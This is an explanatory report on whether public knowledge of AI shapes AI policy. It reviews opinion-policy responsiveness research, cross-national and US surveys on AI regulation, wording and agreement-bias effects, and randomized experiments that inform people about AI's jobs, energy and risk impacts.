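# Does Public Understanding of AI Change What Policies Get Adopted?

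## The steps from public understanding to law

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field know and believe about what AI systems can do, how fast they improve and what harm they might cause. Many researchers and campaigners try to improve it, partly in the hope that people who know more will want different laws and that governments will then pass them. That hope combines two separate claims: that learning about AI changes what people want from government, and that what people want changes what becomes law.

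Researchers study these claims with different methods. To test whether information changes preferences, they can run experiments, showing a video to some people and not to others. To test whether preferences change laws, they mostly have to compare opinion polls with what legislatures did. People often present evidence for one claim as evidence for the other, but a video that increases viewers' support for regulation may not affect any legislature, and a law may match the polls for reasons unrelated to what the public has learned.

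### The chain

Take a bill that would make AI companies let outside experts test powerful systems before release. For public learning to produce that law, all of this has to happen:

1. People receive some information about AI, say a news report about a system that failed a safety test.
2. They believe it and revise their picture of what AI can do or how dangerous it is.
3. They change their minds about policy and come to favor mandatory testing.
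4. They care enough to vote on the issue or to call a representative about it.
5. Lawmakers notice.
6. Somebody introduces the bill, and the leaders of the legislature give it time.
7. It passes.

Public understanding of AI can fail to lead to law at any step. Someone who learns that AI is more capable than they thought may conclude that their country should build it faster, and become less supportive of a bill to regulate it. Someone else may tell a pollster that testing is a good idea and never think about it again. A bill that a large majority supports can fail because a committee chair never schedules it. Lawmakers may also learn about AI from briefings or from each other, and act without public pressure.

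Six terms cover most of what researchers measure along the way.

| Term | Meaning | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What a person correctly knows | Knowing that chatbots sometimes invent facts |
| Risk perception | How likely or how bad a person thinks a harm is | Thinking that AI will probably take one's job |
| Policy preference | What a person says government should do | Wanting a law that requires safety tests |
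| Salience | How much an issue matters to people compared with other issues | Choosing a candidate because of the candidate's views on AI |
| Congruence | A match between what a majority wants and what the law says, whatever caused it | Most residents want labels on AI-made political ads, and state law requires them |
| Responsiveness | A change in policy that happens because opinion changed | Support for labels grows, and legislators pass the requirement for that reason |

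Congruence and responsiveness are the pair that people confuse most, and the research literature doesn't help. The political scientist Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, lists several meanings of "congruence" in use. For some scholars it is a correlation between voters' and legislators' positions, for others the distance between opinion and policy, and for others a simple yes or no on whether the majority got its way. For responsiveness, he writes down the equation that the field commonly relies on:

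Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Here the slope β measures how much more likely a policy becomes as support for it rises. The constant α captures whether government does systematically more or less than the public asks for, and e is everything else. A state could have a steep slope but poor congruence if its AI laws got stricter whenever support for strictness rose but always stayed laxer than the majority wanted. The slope measures only an association. We would expect a positive β if opinion moves policy, but other things can produce one too, so it does not establish responsiveness in the causal sense of the table.

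### What a control group adds

To find out whether a ten-minute video about AI raises support for mandatory testing, researchers can randomly choose who sees it, then ask the same questions of the viewers and a control group that didn't see it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, prior opinions and anything else that might matter, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the video caused the difference. Polling only the viewers, before and after, wouldn't show this, because an AI company might have had a public accident in the meantime, or the viewers might already have been growing more worried.

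Researchers cannot give half the American states a public that favors AI regulation and the other half a public that opposes it, then compare what the legislatures do. They can only check whether laws match public opinion, which is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Suppose a state bans AI-made imitations of political candidates and 80% of residents approve. The residents may have brought the ban about. But a fake recording of the governor may have alarmed voters and legislators in the same week, and the legislators would have acted without any poll. The governor may also have campaigned for the ban and persuaded the public to support it, or a well-connected industry may have wanted it for its own reasons and happened to agree with the voters.

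Chance also produces a lot of congruence. A legislature that decided yes-or-no questions by coin toss would side with the majority half the time. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* used this baseline in a study of ten high-profile issues across the 50 US states. The states had the policy that most of their citizens preferred in 59% of cases, nine percentage points more than chance would produce. Even that difference need not come from lawmakers following opinion, since voters may have elected people who already agreed with them.

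### What happened on other issues

Political scientists have studied the link between opinion and law for decades, nearly always on issues other than AI. Checking whether policy moves in the same direction after opinion changes is a better test than checking whether the two match at a single point in time. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, did this for the United States from 1935 to 1979. They found considerable agreement between changes in preferences and changes in policy, especially when the opinion change was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also concluded that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected opinion.

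Under this design, an old law that happens to agree with the majority no longer counts as evidence of public influence, because the law didn't change. The order of events also gives some protection against the possibility that politicians led and the public followed. But the design can't rule out a common cause, such as a war or recession that moved both voters and lawmakers, and the two authors warned against concluding that democratic responsiveness pervades American politics.

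Large and lasting changes of opinion are also rare. A later paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988), examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once. On 58% of them, opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points, roughly the smallest change between two polls that can be distinguished from sampling error. Of the 556 significant changes, 44% were smaller than 10 points and only 13% were 20 points or more. The changes of 20 points or more usually took many years.

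Short-run changes in opinion came mostly from the news. Page and Shapiro found that statements by experts and commentators in the media were associated with very large changes in opinion. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to inform the public, but they also made clear that the information reaching the public is not always true. AI is newer than most of the subjects in their data and views on it may be less settled, so opinion might move more easily than these figures suggest.

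Other work measures how often policy matches majority opinion at a given moment. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared majority opinion on specific issues in each US state with the state's policy. The two matched only about half the time, though more often on salient issues. A follow-up on immigration and health care, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found the same mismatch with newer data.

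Individual legislators' votes match majority opinion somewhat more often than state policies do. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority opinion in their districts 66% of the time, which is in the usual range for studies of recorded votes. Part of the gap between that figure and the one-half for policies may come from bills that never reach a vote. When a popular proposal stays in committee, state policy still differs from what most citizens want, but no legislator has to vote against the proposal.

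### Whose opinion counts?

All of this treats the public as one body. The best-known study of the past two decades, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), divides it by income. It uses a dataset Gilens had built from polls that asked Americans about 1,779 proposed national policies between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded where 43 prominent interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

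Gilens and Page used a single statistical model to test whether the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when the others were held constant. The preferences of affluent citizens and business groups did, but average citizens had "little or no independent influence" (quoted in Bashir, 2015). If this is right, teaching ordinary people about AI can do little to change AI law unless the teaching also reaches affluent citizens or organized groups.

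An earlier result by Gilens pointed the same way. Across all the proposals, support in every income group predicted adoption, with a slope of 0.31 for the 10th income percentile and 0.49 for the 90th. (A slope of zero would mean that support did not predict adoption.) But rich and poor mostly want the same things, so he then kept only the 723 proposals on which support in the two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among these, the slope was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the rich.

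Bashir criticized the statistical test that Gilens and Page had used. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that unequal influence makes little practical difference. Even where middle-income and affluent Americans differ in how much they like a policy, the policies most popular with one group tend to be the most popular with the other, so policy ends up about where it would if lawmakers listened only to the middle. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, objected that such coincidence is not enough. He has a point when it comes to AI, because people who get their way only when richer people agree with them would gain nothing by changing their minds if richer people did not change theirs. Other researchers doubted that influence differed by income at all. Enns credits a number of scholars, including Branham, Soroka and Wlezien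 (2017) in *When Do the Rich Win?*, with finding similar responsiveness across income groups.

The newest reply goes after the method. Enns argued in 2026 that keeping only the proposals on which groups disagree creates a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data vanishes when one pools the parts. It works like this:

- Some proposals are more popular with the affluent than with the poor. At any given level of support, these pass more often, for whatever reason. Because of how Gilens selected them, support among the poor tends to be on the low side.
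- Other proposals are more popular with the poor. These pass less often, and support among the poor tends to be on the high side.
- Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor pass more often. Pool the two sets, and the proposals that the poor like least include many that pass easily, while those they like most include many that don't. The upward slopes cancel out.

To test this, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 for both groups. In these datasets, Gilens's method gave a typical slope of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data. When Enns accounted for the difference between the two sets of proposals in the real data, the slopes were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

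Enns says those last figures do not prove equal influence. He simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, and his corrected method still returned a slope of 0.31 for them, because their preferences track those of the affluent so closely. Across all the proposals, the correlation between middle-income and affluent preferences is 0.94. The joint model in the 2014 study does not settle the question either, because its results depend heavily on how much measurement error one assumes. Nobody can tell from these data which income group lawmakers follow.

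The preferences of the public as a whole are nearly unrelated to those of interest groups, and Enns found that public opinion strongly predicts policy even with the groups' positions held constant. His coefficients imply that the odds of adoption are about 22 times as high for the most popular proposal in the data as for the least popular. They are about 11 times as high with the most favorable line-up of business groups as with the most hostile, though the difference between the two estimates is within statistical error. This is again an association, and Enns acknowledges that nobody can know whether his model is the true one.

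Billionaires and large campaign donors may well have outsized influence, but a dataset of ordinary polls can't show whether they do. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?*, Andrew Gelman (2026) suggested to Enns that rich people do seem to rule, and that readers have always taken headlines to that effect as relative statements. But the "affluent" in these data are families at the 90th percentile, with an income of just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. This limitation matters for AI because some of the companies facing regulation are among the richest in the world.

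The claim that average opinion has no effect on law lacks good support. The evidence still supports a positive link between public opinion and law, which seems to be stronger on issues people care about, though its cause is uncertain.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a message about the risks of AI reaches 20% of adults and raises support for a bill by 6 percentage points among them. Support among all adults then rises by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. Suppose half of that effect lasts until the legislature takes up the bill, which leaves 0.6 points. (*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* is one study of how much of such an effect lasts.) Suppose also that each 10-point rise in support adds 3 points to the bill's chance of passing. Then the message raises that chance by 0.6 ÷ 10 × 3 = 0.18 points, for instance from 30% to 30.18%. It would take about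 550 such campaigns, on average, to produce one extra law.

The assumption of 3 points per 10 is close to what Gilens's slopes imply. For a bill with a 30% chance of passing, a rise in support from 50% to 60% would add 2.7 points by his slope for the poor and 4.3 by his slope for the affluent. The real effect may well be smaller, because both figures depend on the whole association being causal.

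Changing one assumption at a time shows where the effect gets lost.

| Change to the example | Rise in national support | Rise in the bill's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 points | 0.18 points |
| The whole effect lasts | 1.2 points | 0.36 points |
| The message reaches every adult | 3.0 points | 0.90 points |
| It reaches every adult and the whole effect lasts | 6.0 points | 1.80 points |
| Support counts three times as much toward passage | 0.6 points | 0.54 points |

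In the first half of the chain, the effect shrinks most because not everyone sees the message. A survey experiment in which everyone in one group reads it would find a 6-point shift, ten times the 0.6 points that the country as a whole would retain. An ordinary pair of polls would miss a shift of 0.6 points, which is a tenth of what Page and Shapiro needed to tell a real change from sampling error. Yet even if the message reached everybody and its effect never faded, it would add less than 2 points to the bill's chance of passing, because added public support raises that chance only slightly.

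Salience could increase how much public support raises a bill's chance of adoption. Suppose 70% of voters already favor the bill, but few of them think about it when they vote. If every 10 points of support add 3 points to the bill's chance, the 20 points above an even split add 6. If the issue became important enough to voters to double that rate, the same 20 points would add 12. The bill's chance would rise by 6 points, more than thirty times the effect of the original message, without anyone changing their mind about the policy.

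It is less clear whether a campaign can do that on purpose. Page and Shapiro and Lax and Phillips found that law and opinion are closer together on salient issues, but they didn't show that making an issue salient brings them together. Companies that oppose a bill could also respond to a louder public debate with more lobbying, in which case the rate might not rise at all.

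## What surveys show about knowledge of AI and support for regulation

People in very different countries agree, on average, that AI needs regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that AI requires regulation) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 5.28, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

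That statement is easy to agree with because it leaves out the possible downsides of regulation and who would write the rules. To find out what people choose when they face tradeoffs, the two political scientists ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between proposals with randomly varied features.

### Safety or innovation

Each respondent saw two invented proposals side by side. The proposals could differ in three ways:

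- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The features of each proposal were assigned at random, so if people chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, the stated aim was the reason.

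Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. The figures imply that when the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

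In a 60–40 split, the 40% is still a large minority, though part of it is probably noise. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Respondents also picked the first proposal they were shown 56% of the time. Those who passed the check had slightly stronger preferences.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
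|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
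| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Yet they agreed more than any other group that AI requires regulation. People who tell pollsters that AI needs regulation may have in mind rules that help the industry grow.

The experiment randomizes the proposals but doesn't change what respondents know about AI. It therefore shows which features make a proposal popular, but not how learning more about AI would affect people's preferences.

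### Do people who know more want something different?

Lundgren and Tallberg measured knowledge with three factual questions. Respondents had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as something people fear from AI. About 23% got all three right. They scored 0.26 points higher than everyone else on the seven-point scale of support for regulation, after adjustment for age, education, income, country, perceived risk and several other characteristics. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

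The difference in support between more and less knowledgeable people is small. Even if knowledge caused all of it, an education campaign that brought the other 77% of people up to the more knowledgeable group's level would raise average support by only 0.77 × 0.26 = 0.2 points, from about 5.3 to 5.5. What people want from regulation might change even less. The more knowledgeable group preferred government to private authority more strongly, but both groups preferred safety to innovation by about the same amount.

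Perceived risk has a strong link to policy preferences in American data as well. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults. They gave each person one score for supporting a slowdown of AI development and another for supporting bans on its most advanced forms. Then they tried to predict those scores in three steps:

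1. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the variation between people.
2. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI technology raised this to 20–28%.
3. Adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

In the last step, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of a slowdown and 0.59 more supportive of bans. People who trusted AI technology more were less supportive of both policies.

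Trust in government was associated with more support for regulation, but only after adjusting for the other variables. The unadjusted correlation was close to zero. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between the two, so it is unclear whether people must trust the state before they will want it to regulate AI.

Policy preferences in the AIMS data did not differ by education. People who said they often encounter AI systems or stories about AI were less supportive of slowing AI down. This is roughly the opposite of what the seven-country study would suggest.

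Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of polls and academic studies, mostly from North America and Europe, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They concluded that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. Teaching people about AI might therefore increase both their optimism and some of their worries.

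Some of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts as knowing about AI. Using AI, for example, is different from knowing facts about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month said the government has done too little to regulate it, compared with 63% of heavy users. That difference could be due to chance.

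| What the survey measured | Source | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to three factual questions | Lundgren and Tallberg | More support for regulation, about the same preference for safety |
| Level of education | Lundgren and Tallberg | More support for regulation |
| Level of education | Bullock and colleagues | No difference in support for slowing or banning AI |
| How often people encounter AI or stories about it | Bullock and colleagues | Less support for slowing AI, no difference on bans |
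| How often people used AI in the past month | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Possibly a little less demand for regulation |

### Why a correlation can't show that teaching works

Even if every survey found that knowledgeable people want more regulation, it would not follow that giving people knowledge makes them want it.

Education is the most obvious alternative explanation. In the seven-country study, highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher on support for regulation than people with little education, a much larger difference than the one for AI knowledge. Educated people are also more likely to know what Anthropic is. The study adjusted for education but not for interest in AI. People who follow the news closely may both learn about AI and come to think that government should deal with it. Teaching people about AI would not make them follow the news, so it might not increase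 their support for regulation.

Worry about AI can also lead people to learn about it. A translator who fears losing work to AI may start reading about it and soon be able to name all the big companies. In a survey, this person appears as someone who knows a lot and wants regulation, even though the worry came before the knowledge.

A German study shows how easily an analysis can miss this. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023 to build a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from one answer to another wherever the first helps to predict the second. If the answers are X₁ to Xₙ, and the "parents" of an answer are those with arrows pointing to it, the probability of any full set of answers is

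P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In the network, an answer about legal requirements for AI depends directly on only a few other answers and indirectly on the rest. Knowing about regulation and supporting it seem to have different sources. Whether people had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules depended mainly on how interested they were and whether they looked for information. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the EU's rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough.

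The arrows represent prediction, not necessarily causation. The researchers also ruled out any arrow from opinions about AI to exposure to information before the computer searched for the best diagram. This kept the model easy to interpret, but it meant the model could not represent people like the worried translator, whose opinions affect their exposure to information, however many there were.

The way surveys measure knowledge also creates problems. The German interviewers asked people how well informed they felt, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed without ever having heard of a safety test. The factual quiz in the seven-country study avoids this problem, but one of its three questions is about something people fear from AI. The quiz therefore partly measures awareness of risk, which is closely related to wanting regulation. To separate these explanations, researchers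 have to choose at random who receives the information.

### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute, a US group that campaigns for AI regulation but describes its research as independent, tested how far support depends on the question. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Three of the results were:

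- Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- The same standards beat a ban on AI more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

On its own, the last result could mislead readers into thinking that nearly two thirds of voters want to stop the development of more powerful AI, because only about a fifth chose the ban when they could have standards instead. Support for a local ban on data centers also depended on the alternative. The same ban, identically worded, won 57% against data centers without AI-specific rules and 38% against data centers with guardrails. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, but the question offered no alternative, so the figure probably reflects how people feel about such AI more than which law they would pick.

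The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to the 78% who chose standards over no regulation. The wording of the options helps explain why few people chose no regulation. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for illegal activity.

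When the institute asked voters whether government should focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities, 69% chose safety and 19% chose opportunity. Nearly 80% of those who took a side therefore chose safety, compared with about 60% who chose safety over innovation in the seven-country experiment. Americans were among the respondents in that experiment who preferred safety most strongly. The two questions differ in many ways, but the experiment's more neutral labels probably explain part of the gap.

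Pollsters with no stake in the outcome also find majority support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government has done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it has done too much. The share saying "too little" was 68% in the summer, and both shares are well within the institute's range of 59% to 78%. The spring survey also supports the link with perceived risk. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

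### Agreement bias and opinions made up on the spot

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence or agreement bias. The survey methodologist Jon Krosnick put its size at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). This matters here because the highest figures in AI polling often come from agree-or-disagree questions. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Subtracting ten points would still leave about three quarters of voters in agreement.

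In its AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute asked about support for and opposition to the same policy. It reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, while 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108%, which would be very unlikely if everyone answered consistently.

In Bullock and colleagues' survey, support averaged 4.90 on a seven-point scale with the first wording and 4.60 with the reversed wording, when the second scale is flipped so that higher numbers again mean support. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so most of the support remains when the wording is reversed.

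Agreement bias could also inflate the link between perceived risk and support for regulation, since the AIMS questions on both mostly asked whether people agreed with statements. But it can't account for the whole pattern, because three of the questions about trusting AI technology (four counting game-playing AI) used the same format, and people who agreed with those were less supportive of restrictions.

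The order of questions can also affect answers, as *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes. In the seven-country experiment, the preference for safety was about the same whether a topic came first, second or third. The preference for government over firms grew by 3 to 4 points when a topic came later, roughly the size of that preference on average. People's views on safety seem fairly settled, much more so than their views on who should write the rules.

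It is harder to tell when people have no opinion and make one up. Many will answer a question about a bill they have never heard of, and some will answer one about a bill that doesn't exist. AI polls often ask about specific proposals that few people can have followed. In one 2025 survey, 31% of respondents had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, yet nearly everyone gave an opinion on a detailed proposal for government testing. On some questions, people do say they are unsure. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI, 33% did not choose either, but only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little.

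People who make up answers on the spot should also give different ones a few months later. The center interviewed 1,241 people twice, four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for new data centers in their area. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second.) So these are real attitudes, but many people's answers changed. The center did not publish this correlation for its question on regulation.

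### Surveys that explain the issue first

Pollsters can avoid uninformed answers by briefing people before asking for their views. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does this, and experts from each side of the debate review its material. In its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read about AI's benefits and risks, then read a proposal that AI programs making important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, should have to pass government-approved tests before release. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it before giving their own view.

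Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument in favor convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. In the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. The most successful argument against it, which 69% found convincing, was that federal officials could build their own biases into the tests. At least 48% of all respondents therefore found that argument convincing and still favored the proposal. Such broad support is unlikely to depend on people being unaware of the opposing arguments.

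The survey can't show how the briefing affected opinions, because no comparison group answered without it. Describing the proposed tests as similar to those the government already requires for new drugs may also have raised support for the proposal. And people who find nearly every argument convincing may simply tend to agree.

Other proposals had similar support. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found 78% support for government audits of AI programs already in use and 74% for making companies disclose information about their training data. In its *Common Ground 2026* (2026), 78% of a national sample of 2,509 adults favored testing AI before release and 80% favored a new federal agency for AI. The organization chose the 2026 questions because earlier surveys had found support for them in both parties, according to its *Common Ground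 in Colorado’s Battleground District?* (2026). The agreement between Democrats and Republicans in the 2026 results is therefore partly a product of that choice.

### Concern has grown, but AI ranks low among political issues

Americans are more worried about AI than they were five years ago. In June 2026, 52% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited. The AI Policy Institute found a similar level of concern, 56%, among likely voters in the same month, another sign that its sample is not unusual. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that perceived threat from AI also rose in the AIMS survey between 2021 and 2023.

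The Pew figure has barely moved over the last year. It was 50% in June 2025, and sampling error alone could account for the two-point difference since then. Yet AI advanced quickly in that time. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Claude Mythos because it could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Some people will have heard about such events and become more worried, but too few to clearly change the national figure.

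The share of adults who oppose new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of 2026. Over the same four months, the shares who expected AI to harm the country or thought the government had done too little did not clearly change. Opinion on a local issue related to AI can therefore change quickly without a clear change in general views about AI.

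None of this has made AI a leading political issue. In early 2026 polling by the political research firm Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) had AI at 1% in a list of issues, compared with 15% for government corruption. However, 74% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI will become a more important political issue.

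## Experiments that inform people about AI's progress, jobs and costs

Researchers have run more than a dozen experiments that give randomly chosen people information about AI or automation. In most of them, the information changed what people believed about AI much more than what they wanted government to do about it.

### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more government action when they read that AI will soon take jobs. They surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI and robots to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no forecast.

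All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies. These included limits on automation, retraining programs and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

Overall, people who read a forecast were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies. An earlier date did not generally increase worry or support, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast produced a statistically significant increase in worry about job loss. The effect of the 2026 forecast may have just missed the significance threshold, so this doesn't prove that a distant date worries people more than a near one.

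A survey of this size can also miss real effects. If the four groups were about equal in size, comparing all the readers with the control group would reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, or 6 to 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The comparison would probably miss a 3-point effect, which could still matter to a campaigner.

### Messages about energy, benefits and risks

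In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested two messages about AI and energy in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read nothing.

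Respondents answered on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive message raised people's belief that AI is good for the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, falling by 4.2 points after the positive message and rising by 5.4 after the negative one.

The evidence for these two smaller effects is not strong. Brodeur and his coauthors used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.069 for the positive message and p = 0.027 for the negative one. One-sided tests were legitimate here because they had registered their predictions in advance, but the more common two-sided test would double both p-values, leaving both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

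Readers of every version also rated themselves less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Perhaps the texts made them notice how little they knew. If so, surveys that ask people how well informed they feel could show a decline even when people have learned something.

Longer texts on a wider range of subjects produced a similar pattern. A May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans used two mock news articles of roughly 400 words, one on AI's benefits and one on its risks, both covering jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, beliefs about AI's effects became 0.40 points more positive among people who read about benefits and 0.80 points more negative among those who read about risks. The article on risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points (p = 0.008), while the article on benefits did not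 lower it.

To compare the two experiments, we can express each change as a percentage of the length of its scale.

| Message | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses as much energy as whole countries | −15% | +2.7% |
| AI saves energy in buildings | +10% | −2.1% (may be chance) |
| Article on AI's risks | −13% | +3.5% |
| Article on AI's benefits | +7% | No decrease |

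Where support for regulation changed, it changed about a fifth to a quarter as much as beliefs did. The real gap may be smaller, because the belief questions came close to asking people what they had just read. But the news-article experiment excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and this filter couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article. The remaining readers may therefore have already been more careful than the control group, which could explain part of the 0.21 points.

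### Using AI and working under it

People also learn about AI by using it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing texts and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers asked about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

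People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs because of technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, either to people like them or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or to want government to limit it. Yet they were clearly more supportive of government-provided training. Support for job guarantees and unemployment benefits also seemed to rise, but those increases could more easily be due to chance.

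Haslberger and his coauthors explain this as concern for others, saying that people found AI useful themselves and worried about workers who might not. This explanation is plausible, but they did not preregister it, and they had predicted that users would fear for their own jobs and like AI less. The increase in support for training also came entirely from men. If the result holds, hands-on learning makes people want less regulation of AI and more help for workers. Asking only whether it makes them want "more government" would miss both effects.

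Being managed by an algorithm seems to teach people less. A field experiment that began in February 2023 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay, separated this kind of experience from information:

1. American workers said whether they wanted algorithms to replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols and who gets food stamps. They also saw descriptions of two tasks, one paying $1 and the other $3.
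2. Three days later, they learned that they had been given the better-paid task or turned down for it, and that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided this. In fact the decision was random, and the work was the same.
3. The work was to rate the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers got comments mostly about AI's benefits, some got comments mostly about its risks, and others got comments about fashion.
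4. Four to seven days later, an apparently different employer surveyed them again, and 1,502 completed the survey.

Workers managed by an algorithm had the same views on algorithms in government as workers managed by a person, even when the algorithm had turned them down. Those managed by the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the work, so they had noticed the algorithm.

Reading comments about AI's benefits raised support by 12 percentage points for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and reading about its risks lowered support by 8. Workers who had been skeptical of AI also became more favorable after reading about its benefits, so the comments didn't persuade only people who already agreed with them. The comments had little effect on support for using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders, where opposition was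 strongest.

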